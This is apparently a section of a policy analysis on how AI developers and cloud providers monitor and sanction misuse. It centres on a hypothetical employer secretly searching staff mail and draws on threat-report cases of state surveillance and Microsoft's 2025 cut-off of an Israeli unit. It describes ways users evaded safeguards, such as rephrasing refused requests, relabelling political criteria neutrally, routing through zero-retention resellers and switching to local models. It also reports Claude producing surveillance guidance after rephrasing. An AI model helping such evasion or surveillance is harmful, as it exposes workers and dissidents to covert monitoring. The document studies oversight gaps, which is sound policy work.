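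The sealed format makes selective deletion harder. The employer can't open the records to find the ones about the leaflet, so unless it can match a record to a search by its ID or time, it would have to delete many unrelated records too. To avoid an alert, it would also have to delete them before the software scans them. Anthropic receives any alert the software raises, so deleting the record afterwards removes the evidence but not the alert.

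Whoever controls an encryption key can usually revoke it, which would make the whole store unreadable at once. Revoking it would be conspicuous, and Anthropic would presumably notice the monitoring fail, but an employer in a panic might do it anyway. OpenAI's second storage option keeps the text on OpenAI's machines, so the customer may be less able to delete it quietly, but would still control the key. OpenAI's preview gives no minimum period that customers must keep their records.

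Most employers in version B wouldn't need to do any of this, because they could keep the mail-searching agent on an older model under Legacy ZDR and there would be no log to delete.

### What internal compliance can add

One argument for these systems is that, at a firm like the banks that helped design EFS, a Safety Case would probably reach several people, some with a professional duty to report wrongdoing. Those banks have compliance departments and internal auditors, and they face questions from regulators. In its statement for Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo mentions obligations to employees as well as to customers and regulators.

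An alert also creates a record. If the software at the example employer filed a case about staff surveillance and the security team closed it as an authorised investigation, the firm would still have a dated entry showing the warning, and couldn't easily claim later that it hadn't known. A secret search for union organisers depends on few people knowing about it, so even a weak alert raises the risk for the firm.

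How useful this monitoring is depends on the employer. The customers Anthropic consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security calls them a self-selected group of large buyers. The example employer has 2,000 staff and may have a security team of three. Its compliance officer, if it has one, reports to the leadership that ordered the search.

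A firm's compliance department does not necessarily enforce the developer's rules either, because its main job is to keep the company within the law. A good compliance officer should object if version B is illegal. If it breaks only Anthropic's usage policy, as a search for a single critic might, the officer would have to defend a software supplier's contract terms against her own management.

### What a category signal can support

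The developer can also act without the customer's help. A bank's fraud software blocks a card when the pattern of payments looks wrong, and the bank finds out afterwards whether the owner was on holiday. A developer could likewise act on the category and severity of a suspected violation and learn the explanation later. Both companies' rules seem to allow this.

In the earlier example with 100 investigation firms among 10,000 customers, a developer that suspended every account with five flags would cut off nearly 60 honest firms for each violator. Monitoring software that reads whole sequences of requests should do better than a count of flags, but it would still have trouble distinguishing version A from version B.

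A suspended firm could appeal, but under PSP it would have to decide whether to show OpenAI the flagged material. The firm in version A would be sending staff mail and details of a theft to the company it had paid for privacy. A law firm might be unable to share anything. OpenAI therefore couldn't treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, and a dishonest employer could give the same legitimate reasons for refusing.

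After repeated alerts, the developer could send a letter asking for the monitoring notice and evidence of consent, which would be more proportionate than a suspension. Neither request requires anyone to read staff mail. An honest firm that had collected both documents could send them in an afternoon. The employer in version B would have to admit that it had no consent, refuse to answer or invent something. EFS already has a channel for this exchange, the customer's report on each Safety Case, though Anthropic hasn't said that it uses the reports this way.

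The severity rating might determine whether anyone writes the letter, because staff will handle the highest-rated alerts first. OpenAI hasn't published its scale, but a system built to find cyberattacks and biological weapons will probably rank a mailbox search near the bottom.

A worker's complaint could move it up. If a worker at the example employer wrote to Anthropic three weeks after the search, Anthropic could check for alerts but would have to ask the employer about the records, because it couldn't open them itself. The employer would then know that somebody had complained, and in a small department it might soon work out who.

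## Account bans in OpenAI's and Anthropic's threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports that describe misuse they have found and the users they have banned for it. Many of the cases involve surveillance, mostly by police forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors. No case study in OpenAI's reports of February 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, or in Anthropic's report of September 2026, is about an employer banned for monitoring its own staff.

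That finding applies only to those four reports. Anthropic published three others in 2025, and OpenAI has published several more. The government cases still show what kind of evidence leads to a ban and what happens afterwards.

### OpenAI's surveillance cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) covers a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company named "Peer Review". The users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese office hours and seemed to type their prompts by hand. They asked ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a tool that would scan X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to join human rights protests in the West. They claimed to have used it to send reports to the Chinese security services. Someone using another account in the group asked ChatGPT to fix the tool's code.

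OpenAI banned the accounts. It couldn't verify the claims about the tool or tell whether anyone had used the code, and it saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. The code mostly called Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that anyone can download. OpenAI had therefore detected the sales and repair work, but any surveillance happened where it couldn't see it.

In the same report, OpenAI said the rule it was applying prohibited "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals". The press coverage from September 2025 mentioned only unauthorised monitoring or surveillance. The quoted wording has no exception for authorised communications surveillance, so read literally it covers an agent that reads staff mail with management's approval. But that reading would also cover version A, which OpenAI presumably didn't intend, since it reportedly searched for leakers itself.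 The wording also comes from a one-sentence summary of the policy in a passage mainly about governments, so it's weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an employer.

The users in OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, again mostly wanted documents. One, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Another wanted project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. Others asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but ChatGPT found only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI banned the users. It couldn't confirm whether any Chinese agency had used the travel-warning system or the probe,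 and it thought these were individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case that began with a single ChatGPT account, whose user had links to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and other critics. The reports mentioned over 100 tactics, such as filing false complaints to get a critic's social media account suspended. OpenAI could check some of the claims online. For example, the user described spreading a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and OpenAI found press coverage of such a campaign from 2023. It couldn't confirm others, including a claim about thousands of abusive complaints filed against another critic.

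In June 2026 OpenAI reported another ban of accounts that probably came from China. According to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), the users got help designing social media monitoring systems, but mainly produced comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy. The bans OpenAI announced in August and October 2026 were for influence operations (Paganini, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, 2026; Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

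### Anthropic's surveillance cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a whole chapter on surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summed it up as evidence that spying on dissidents, journalists and activists is getting easier as models improve. That seems right, but the cases can't show how fast such use is growing, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. These are the seven main ones:

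| Users | People they watched | What they had Claude do | Accounts banned | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor | Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Sort people by location, social group and politics; write posts for fake personas | One | Whether anyone used the results against real people |
| A probable contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria and Uyghur journalists abroad | Find people with money or family troubles; draft and translate recruitment messages | Several | Who ordered the work |
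| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong, Taiwanese Presbyterians | Compile dossiers on scandals and other leverage | A group | Which office ran it |
| Chinese police and state security users | Petitioners, rights defenders and protest organisers | Write daily briefings; name people to "control"; scout protest venues | Three | The users' exact positions |
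| A probable contractor for the Chinese government | Dissidents, minorities, labour and student activists | Score news and posts by political sensitivity; write official briefings | Two linked groups | Which agencies were the clients |
| Two Iranian security units | Iranians at home and opposition accounts abroad | Build spying tools; analyse 155,216 tweets | 16 | One unit's claim to have profiled 6,388 people in a year |
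| A probable consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Design and program a national interception system | One | Who the consultant was |

Claude did not reliably refuse these requests. When one of the Chinese users asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest, Claude refused. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens and recommended measures such as intercepting them before they could file complaints. Another user ran a surveillance pipeline over many sessions without any intervention. If requests this open can get through, the carefully worded version B probably can too.

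Claude also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but often helped them write the software for it. This is a problem for the rule against building surveillance tools, which otherwise gives Anthropic its best chance to act early. Still, programming requests sometimes reveal their purpose. In the Mali case, the user wanted to remove a warrant requirement from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. A request from a programmer at the example employer to remove a consent check from the mail-searching agent would be equally good evidence of purpose, and much better than anything in the manager's prompt.

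### How the developers found out

Neither company explains what first drew its attention to any of these surveillance cases. OpenAI says in general terms that it combines traditional investigation with its own AI tools. Anthropic explains more about how it found influence operations. It found most of them through its own detection systems and investigations, but OpenAI told it about one in Kenya, and researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner alerted it to another. Meta has given OpenAI leads, and in one case a scammer happened to text an OpenAI investigator.

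Once investigators looked at the prompts, the users' purpose was usually plain. The religious affairs desk used a template with a section for exploitable leverage. Another user told Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the Chinese state. These users concealed their identities, mostly with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, but they often revealed who they were by mentioning their job or pasting in an official form.

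In the employer example, Anthropic knows who the customer is from the contract and the bills, but not why the manager wants the ranking, so skill at identifying users doesn't help. OpenAI notes that much threat activity falls in a "gray zone", where a prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so it looks at how threat actors behave over time. This works best for groups that investigators already know, and an ordinary firm with 2,000 staff has no such history.

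Workplace misuse also lacks public traces. A secret search of staff email, for example, leaves nothing online unless somebody leaks it, whereas OpenAI could search the web for the fake obituary, and Anthropic could compare S2T's work with a sales brochure that journalists had obtained from leaked files.

Both companies banned the accounts they found being used for surveillance. Anthropic also updated its detection systems and, in some cases, shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities. It doesn't mention contacting any of the people under surveillance, though it reports working with victims of the data thieves ShinyHunters to repair the damage. A hacked company can respond to a warning by changing its passwords, while contacting a dissident could be dangerous. Still, these cases give a worker at the example employer little reason to expect a warning from Anthropic,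 even if it banned her employer.

### The nearest thing to an employer case

One user whom Anthropic banned was judging staff by their politics. The user, a Russian speaker in Bangui, Central African Republic, produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The user had Claude write scoring rules for staff, a three-strike dismissal process, and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operation then scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the user gave the weighting a neutral label and continued.

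Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it for running a covert influence operation. Its report lists the station's scoring of staff as one finding among several and doesn't treat it as a violation in its own right. The station also scored work that staff had handed in, which is less intrusive than searching their mail. So this isn't a precedent for banning an employer over surveillance, and an ordinary newspaper that scored its staff the same way might have kept its account.

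The case is still relevant to version B. The neutral label was enough to overcome Claude's objection, and the label "at risk of disengagement" might be too. Anthropic discovered the scoring only because the researchers who track Wagner had reported the operation for a different reason.

Other cases in these reports also touch on work:

- The Iranian units vetted candidates for official positions on the government's behalf.
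- A romance scam in Cambodia used ChatGPT to track the performance of its "Lead Generation", "Reception" and "Supervisor" teams.
- A scam centre in Myanmar used it to allocate desks and dormitory places.
- Bot Mutiny reports that the staff of a Russian front organisation in Latin America apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

The developers banned these users for other offences, such as fraud or covert propaganda. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI banned an API customer as well as ChatGPT accounts. The example employer also uses the API, which evidently doesn't protect against a ban, although OpenAI doesn't mention whether the banned customer had ZDR.

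OpenAI has a category for deception at work, but the employer is the victim in its cases. Its February 2025 report and the June edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describe bans for schemes to get people hired under false pretences. The February cases resembled a North Korean scheme to earn money from Western companies. The users generated CVs and references, then used ChatGPT to do the job and to invent excuses for avoiding video calls. Microsoft and Google had already published descriptions of such schemes, so OpenAI could compare its cases with them. Nobody has published a similar description of employers who search staff email with an AI agent.

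### What the ban totals leave out

The threat reports cover a tiny fraction of enforcement. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the following six months.

This increase doesn't show that misuse rose eightfold, let alone surveillance, because the total combines breaches of the usage policy with breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on where people may use Claude. Some of the increase may come from networks that open accounts in bulk and resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one campaign, and Alibaba used nearly 5,000 in one of its two main pools. But the accounts that Anthropic counts in all such campaigns by Chinese developers make up well under 1% of the total, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

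OpenAI counts networks rather than accounts in its threat reports. It disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can be one person with several accounts or an organisation with hundreds of staff, so OpenAI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

Neither company reports business accounts separately, which also makes the appeals hard to interpret. Users won 42,000 appeals against Anthropic in the first half of 2026, equal to 0.4% of all its bans. But if 95% of the banned accounts were throwaways that nobody would bother to defend, the remaining 570,000 belonged to real users, and at least 7% of those bans were wrong. If businesses held only a small share of the 570,000, the error rate for businesses could be much higher or lower than that.

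Anthropic's reports also omit the number of accounts it examined for each kind of violation, and without that number a count of zero means little. If a share p of customers are violators and Anthropic examines n customers at random, the chance of finding no violators is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers had examined 10,000 business accounts for employee surveillance and found none, they could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 0.03%, assuming they recognised every violation they saw. If they recognised only one in five, the limit would rise to 0.15%, or 150 violators among 100,000 business customers. If nobody examined any accounts for employee surveillance, finding no employers doing it is not evidence that it is rare.

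### Why no employer appears

Perhaps employers rarely use these models to spy on staff. They can buy monitoring software made for the purpose, and many would hesitate to send evidence of their own misconduct to another company. The threat reports can't show whether this is true. Anthropic's September report has roughly 45 cases. If 1,000 of its 11.4 million bans had been for surveillance by employers, a random sample of 45 bans would have about a 0.4% chance of including even one of them. Anthropic doesn't pick cases at random, and a well-known company caught spying on union organisers would be more likely to be included, but a more ordinary case, such as a logistics firm that ranked its warehouse staff, could easily go unmentioned.

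It seems more likely that the investigators aren't looking. Anthropic says its surveillance chapter is about state-aligned groups, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors. Its investigations can be thorough. It recently reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could check for mailbox searches by business customers in the same way, at least where it holds the text. Nothing in either company's reports suggests that anyone has tried.

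ZDR also hides some cases, but it isn't a complete explanation. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The request led Anthropic to a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists and used a ZDR service to conceal what they sent. But the platform's developers also used Claude outside ZDR for their own work, where they discussed customers who disliked the safety blocks. An employer can expose itself in the same way. Anthropic also caught a Moscow procurement manager who was evading export controls, even though each request for a quote or a supplier's address looked mundane. A determined investigator can therefore sometimes get past both ZDR and ambiguous wording, but something has to prompt the investigation, and an ambiguous mailbox search is unlikely to do so.

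The companies may also settle such cases privately. If Anthropic suspected a paying customer with 2,000 users of a violation, calling the customer's lawyers would be a more natural first step than a ban. A customer that stopped after a warning would not appear in the ban total or in a report on banned accounts. There's no public evidence that this has happened with employee surveillance, but a private settlement wouldn't leave any, so it's difficult to estimate precisely how likely this is.

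Finally, a developer might ban employers without disclosing it, perhaps because of confidentiality clauses or the risk of a lawsuit, but this explanation is less convincing. Anthropic publicly named businesses it linked to banned accounts, including a French advertising agency, a Turkish technology company and S2T. It could also report on an employer without naming it, as it did in its biological cases, where it described the conduct in detail but withheld the names of institutions and countries.

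The most likely explanation is that neither company searches for this, and that the few cases their systems might flag by accident look like ordinary security work. Private settlements may account for some of the rest. A breakdown of bans and warnings by rule and type of customer would help test these explanations without naming anyone.

### What a ban stops

An account ban works best early in a project. Anthropic banned S2T's account while the vendor's surveillance platform was still a pilot, and found no sign that S2T had yet used the platform's later stages against real targets. In the Mali case, the consultant had already built the interception system before the ban. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban stopped further design work but did not shut down the system, which runs on the intelligence service's own machines with locally installed models.

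Refusals have the same limit. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort relied partly on DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that its staff ran locally.

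Some banned users return. The operator of the life sciences platform regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention (ZDR). Its developers also set the platform to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. One person producing fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

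The example employer would find it harder to return under a false identity, because it has a registered name, a finance department and staff who would notice if the company started paying for Claude with a stranger's credit card. But it has no need to, since it can openly buy a model from another developer. Anthropic shares information on threat groups with its competitors, and the tip about Kenya shows that OpenAI does too. Sharing a business customer's name over a suspected breach of contract would be much harder to justify, and neither company mentions doing so.

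Switching to another model wouldn't take long. The employer owns the agent's connections to the mail system, so its programmers would mainly have to point the software at the new model, adapt the instructions and test the results. They could also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The Peer Review users apparently considered Llama 3.1 8B good enough to analyse social media posts, and a model of that size can run on a single good graphics card. It might produce a cruder ranking than Claude, but finding everyone who mentioned a leaflet isn't difficult.

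Running the search on an open-weight model on the employer's own machines would also avoid all the measures described in the previous sections. No outside company would run a classifier, hold a log or receive an alert, and a worker who found out about the search would have no developer to report it to. A ban could therefore leave the staff in version B slightly worse off if the employer responds by moving the same search to such a model.

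The threat of a ban may still deter employers, because a company usually has many other uses for its account. If the example employer's programmers and customer service team depend on Claude, the firm would lose far more from a ban than it would gain from a list of union organisers. Its technology department would also ask why the service had stopped, and the secret would start to spread beyond the security department. This gives the developer more influence over an ordinary business than over an intelligence agency. But the threat works only if the employer thinks there is a real chance of getting caught, and the published cases give it no reason to think so.

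### What a wrongful ban costs

The same dependence makes mistakes expensive. No public estimate exists of what a wrongful ban costs a business, but it can be roughly calculated. If 500 of the example employer's 2,000 staff use Claude every day, and each loses an hour a day without it, the firm loses $25,000 per working day at $50 an hour. Over a two-week appeal, that comes to $250,000, not counting losses from any customer service that stops working. A firm that could switch to another model in two days would lose much less, while one that had built its main product on Claude could lose its customers.

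These costs matter more when the evidence is poor. In the earlier calculations for flags counted by account, bans without review would at best hit 1.5 honest firms for each guilty one and cost those honest firms about $375,000 in total. If the customers included workplace investigators, the bans would hit nearly 60 honest firms for each guilty one and cost them about $15 million. The guilty employer might still be running the same search on another model by the end of the month.

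A full ban is hard to defend on those terms, at least before anyone has asked the customer for an explanation. An immediate ban is easier to defend during a cyberattack, because each hour of access can do serious damage and the attacker is unlikely to answer questions honestly. A secret search of staff mail can also do serious damage, but mostly afterward, when the employer decides what to do with the list.

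Anthropic could instead suspend only the workspace where the mail-searching agent runs and ask for the monitoring notice. In version A, the theft investigation would stall for a few days while everyone else at the firm kept working. In version B, the employer could still move the agent to another model, but it would have to answer Anthropic's questions to keep Claude for the rest of the company.

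## Cloud providers and Microsoft's 2025 cut-off of an Israeli military unit

If the example employer buys its model through a cloud provider, that provider may be the one looking for misuse, rather than the model's developer. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data, runs the monitoring and contacts the customer. Amazon or Google therefore has to notice when a customer breaks Anthropic's rule against tracking people without consent.

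Cloud companies can also act without reading customers' content. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli military unit over mass phone surveillance, relying on its own business records and a newspaper investigation.

### Which company does the monitoring

AWS sells Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data under the same retention policy as its own API. In Microsoft Foundry, which company handles the data depends on the model. Anthropic processes the data for Claude, but Microsoft says it hosts OpenAI's models itself and doesn't make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. An employer that switched from Claude to a GPT model inside Foundry would therefore change which company can see its requests.

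Google describes its procedure in the most detail. For its ordinary Gemini models it works like this:

1. Automated classifiers look for possible violations.
2. If they find suspicious activity that needs investigating, Google may log the customer's prompts and keep them for up to 90 days.
3. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for clarification.
4. If the customer doesn't address the problem, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google may suspend or terminate access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services.

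The last step gives Google more leverage than Anthropic has, because a firm that keeps its website and databases on Google Cloud could lose those too. A mistake would also do the firm more harm.

Google applies the logging only to customers on its standard online terms. By default, it exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which larger firms tend to sign.

Google has stricter rules for models it calls "Advanced AI", which include every version of Claude Fable and Mythos and several families of OpenAI models. It keeps logs of all prompts and responses for these models for up to 30 days. Under its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google stores the logs outside the customer's account, and the customer's encryption key doesn't protect them. An employer running version B therefore couldn't delete the logs or make them unreadable by revoking a key, as it might try to do under EFS.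 It could ask for zero data retention, but the model's developer has to approve that.

The addendum lets Google review this text for breaches of its own policies and of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". Google also uses its monitoring to enforce Anthropic's terms. A Google reviewer who saw version B could therefore treat it as a violation, even though the rule is Anthropic's.

The addendum covers Opus and Sonnet, the Claude models an employer would more likely use to search mail, only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's programme for vetted cybersecurity work. It is unclear whether the ordinary procedure covers their other uses, because Google's heading for it mentions only "Google models".

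### Amazon's and Microsoft's terms

The three companies keep very different amounts of text for monitoring:

| Model and cloud service | Text kept for monitoring | Who may read it | Does the developer receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No |
| OpenAI's main models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | No |
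| Ordinary Gemini models, standard terms | Flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Google staff | Google is the developer |
| Ordinary Gemini models, Master Agreement | None by default | Nobody | Google is the developer |
| Claude Fable 5, managed by Google | All, for up to 30 days | Google staff | Google's and Anthropic's pages disagree |
| OpenAI models in Foundry | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft staff | No |
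| The same, with modified abuse monitoring | None | Nobody | No |

If Bedrock's automated checks suggest a violation, AWS may email the customer to ask how it uses Bedrock, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. The email goes to the address on the AWS account, which at the example employer would probably belong to the technology department, not to the security manager who ordered the search. In version B this could be more useful than an EFS alert, because someone who didn't know the secret would have to ask what the agent was for. But an honest firm could also lose access if the address belonged to a former employee and nobody saw the email.

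Microsoft's system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct or product terms. A search repeated every Monday would be flagged only if something about its content looked abusive. When the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. AI models usually review the sample first, and Microsoft's staff look at it if necessary. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending them, except in severe or recurring cases.

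Some customers can get what Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring, which removes the storage and the human review. Automated checks can still examine each request. If they detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review to reduce the risk of further limits. Accepting review makes sense for an honest firm whose requests were wrongly flagged, but the employer in version B would probably refuse and move its agent elsewhere.

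Microsoft offers this option only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. As with Google's exemption, the customers that can avoid having staff read their prompts are often those with the closest commercial ties to the company. The cloud company holds more contracts, invoices and emails about these customers, although it sees less of what they type.

### What reaches the developer

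Anthropic learns little about customers on Bedrock. In an earlier version of its abuse-detection page, AWS reserved the right to compile classifier results and share them with model developers, but not the underlying text. The newer version drops that sentence, so AWS no longer tells customers that it might share these results, though Anthropic may still receive them.

AWS has also dropped its June requirement that Fable 5 customers share their data with Anthropic, a requirement that had no alternative setting at launch, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* still say that customers agree to let Anthropic retain and review data from Covered Models, including data from cloud platforms, but Anthropic has no practical way to do this on Bedrock.

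Google and Anthropic give different accounts of where Fable 5 data goes when customers use the model through Google. Google's documentation says that customers must share the data with Anthropic, and that "Google and Model Providers" use automated tools to analyse the logs. Anthropic tells customers that the data stays in Google's cloud. Google's wording may be left over from the June launch, when AWS had a similar rule. The difference matters to customers deciding whether to send staff mail through the service.

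Developers have a say when a customer asks for an exemption. AWS decides on zero data retention (ZDR) for each account and model "in coordination with the model provider", and Google requires the provider's approval. Anthropic could question the applicant at that point, as it could when selling ZDR directly. After approval, it would depend on the cloud company to notice a violation, and the monitoring terms at AWS, Google and Microsoft contain no promise to tell the developer about a suspension.

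### Microsoft's first review found no violation

The customer in Microsoft's case was Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency similar in role to the US National Security Agency. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. According to a Guardian investigation reposted in AURDIP's *‘A million calls an hour’*, Sariel won Nadella's support for giving the unit a customised, separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store there, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

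By early 2025 Microsoft was under pressure over its work for the Israeli military. The Associated Press published an investigation in February, according to The New Arab, and some Microsoft employees protested. The company carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. Together they interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents.

On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own machines, or into the ministry's government cloud, which ran on other companies' services.

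Less than three months later, on 6 August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military* quotes a later Guardian report that the collection was as large as 8,000 terabytes and was held in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. The Decoder notes that leaked Microsoft documents listed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, but that it wasn't clear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

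Microsoft missed this because it did not know what the files contained, not because of either blind spot. The Guardian reported that the recordings were on Microsoft's own computers, in an area Microsoft had helped set up. But on an invoice, they would have looked much the same as a large volume of encrypted backups.

### The second review relied on business records

On 15 August Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. It said the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations" that the company's earlier review hadn't covered.

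Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had worked from the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They didn't open any of the ministry's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, showing that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments.

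Smith's message went out on 25 September. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), which carries Reuters' report, gives the same date. Microsoft had disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but it continued its cybersecurity work in Israel and still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and translation tools.

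Microsoft published a final account in June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, with the factual findings unchanged. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary mentions no evidence from the ministry.

Microsoft acted after confirming that the storage and AI services existed where the Guardian had said they did. It never proved from the files that they contained civilians' phone calls, and it left the customer to provide evidence of innocence. This is close to the standard in Anthropic's current policy, which allows sanctions on suspicion. The standard seems reasonable here because several people had independently described the project to journalists and the customer had a chance to reply, but it would be much less reasonable if the only evidence were a large storage bill.

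### Why the allegation made the records useful

Microsoft presumably had many of the same records in May. It learned from the Guardian's report which unit, data centre and type of data to look for. Having those details also changes how much the records can prove.

Suppose that one in 1,000 large cloud customers stores illegally collected phone calls, and that 90% of those customers and 3% of innocent ones buy an unusual combination of foreign storage and AI services. (These figures are invented.) If Microsoft searched its accounts for that combination, it would find about 0.9 guilty customers and 30 innocent ones for every 1,000 customers, so only about 3% of its suspects would be guilty.

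Now suppose a newspaper names one customer, and Microsoft thinks the report is as likely to be right as wrong. If Microsoft then finds the same combination in that customer's account, the probability that the report is right rises from 50% to about 97%, because the combination is 30 times as common among guilty customers as among innocent ones.

The same records are far more useful for checking an accusation than for finding a suspect. This probably explains part of the difference between Microsoft's two reviews. The first may also have been less thorough, or the people who conducted it may have been less eager to find a problem with an important customer. As a follow-up, Microsoft plans to look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. That could mean some employees knew more than they were allowed to pass on, though Microsoft doesn't say so.

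### The data moved before the cut-off

Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian's first report, but the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to AWS, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment, so it is unclear whether the transfer to AWS took place.

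A cut-off may achieve little by itself when the customer can move thousands of terabytes at short notice. The example employer would only have to move an agent. Microsoft's decision at least denied the unit those services and alerted other cloud companies to what the data might be. It is unclear whether those companies would act. EFF, a digital rights group, had asked Google and Amazon how they were keeping their own human rights promises, and neither gave a substantive answer.

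The 50 days also matter for anyone relying on stored prompts as evidence. If Microsoft's evidence had been text that it deleted after 30 days, everything from before the article would have been gone by early September unless someone had ordered it kept. Invoices and emails last much longer. A developer that receives an accusation should therefore preserve any relevant text on the first day, before debating what it means.

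### A staff-mail search leaves a much smaller trail

Microsoft's rule prohibits mass surveillance of civilians, so the amount of data is itself evidence of a violation. Anthropic's tracking rule has no minimum size, so an employer can break it by searching one person's mailbox, while many searches may be legitimate if everyone has agreed to them.

The example employer also has far less data. If each of its 2,000 staff handles 50 emails every working day, each with 5 kilobytes of text, a month of mail comes to about 11 gigabytes. The Guardian's figure for the phone recordings is more than 700,000 times larger. The employer already stores that mail, so searching it wouldn't noticeably increase its storage bill.

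The bill for using the model wouldn't help much either. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and 5,000 of those emails contain about 6 million tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, it would cost about $30 for the agent to read them once. The agent also resends the conversation repeatedly, but even if that made the cost ten times higher, $300 would be easy to overlook at a firm that sends 5,000 requests a day.

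Correspondence is more promising. If the employer in version B asked the cloud company's engineers for help connecting an agent to staff mail, the emails might describe the agent's purpose. A suspicious Microsoft engineer could now report the concern, anonymously if necessary, through a channel the company set up after the Israeli case. But a firm of 2,000 people can build such an agent from public documentation without asking anyone for help.

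Outsiders are also less likely to raise the alarm. The Guardian had sources in a large military project and leaked documents from Microsoft. In version B, perhaps five people know about the search, and most of them wanted it. A worker might eventually find out, but a newspaper is unlikely to spend months investigating how one medium-sized company identified the author of a leaflet. The case also wouldn't provoke strong feelings among thousands of people at the cloud company.

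### The example employer on Bedrock

Suppose the employer runs version B on Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, and a former member of the security team sends the ranking to a journalist. AWS has kept none of the prompts and Anthropic can't access the accounts where the model runs, so neither company can read the search.

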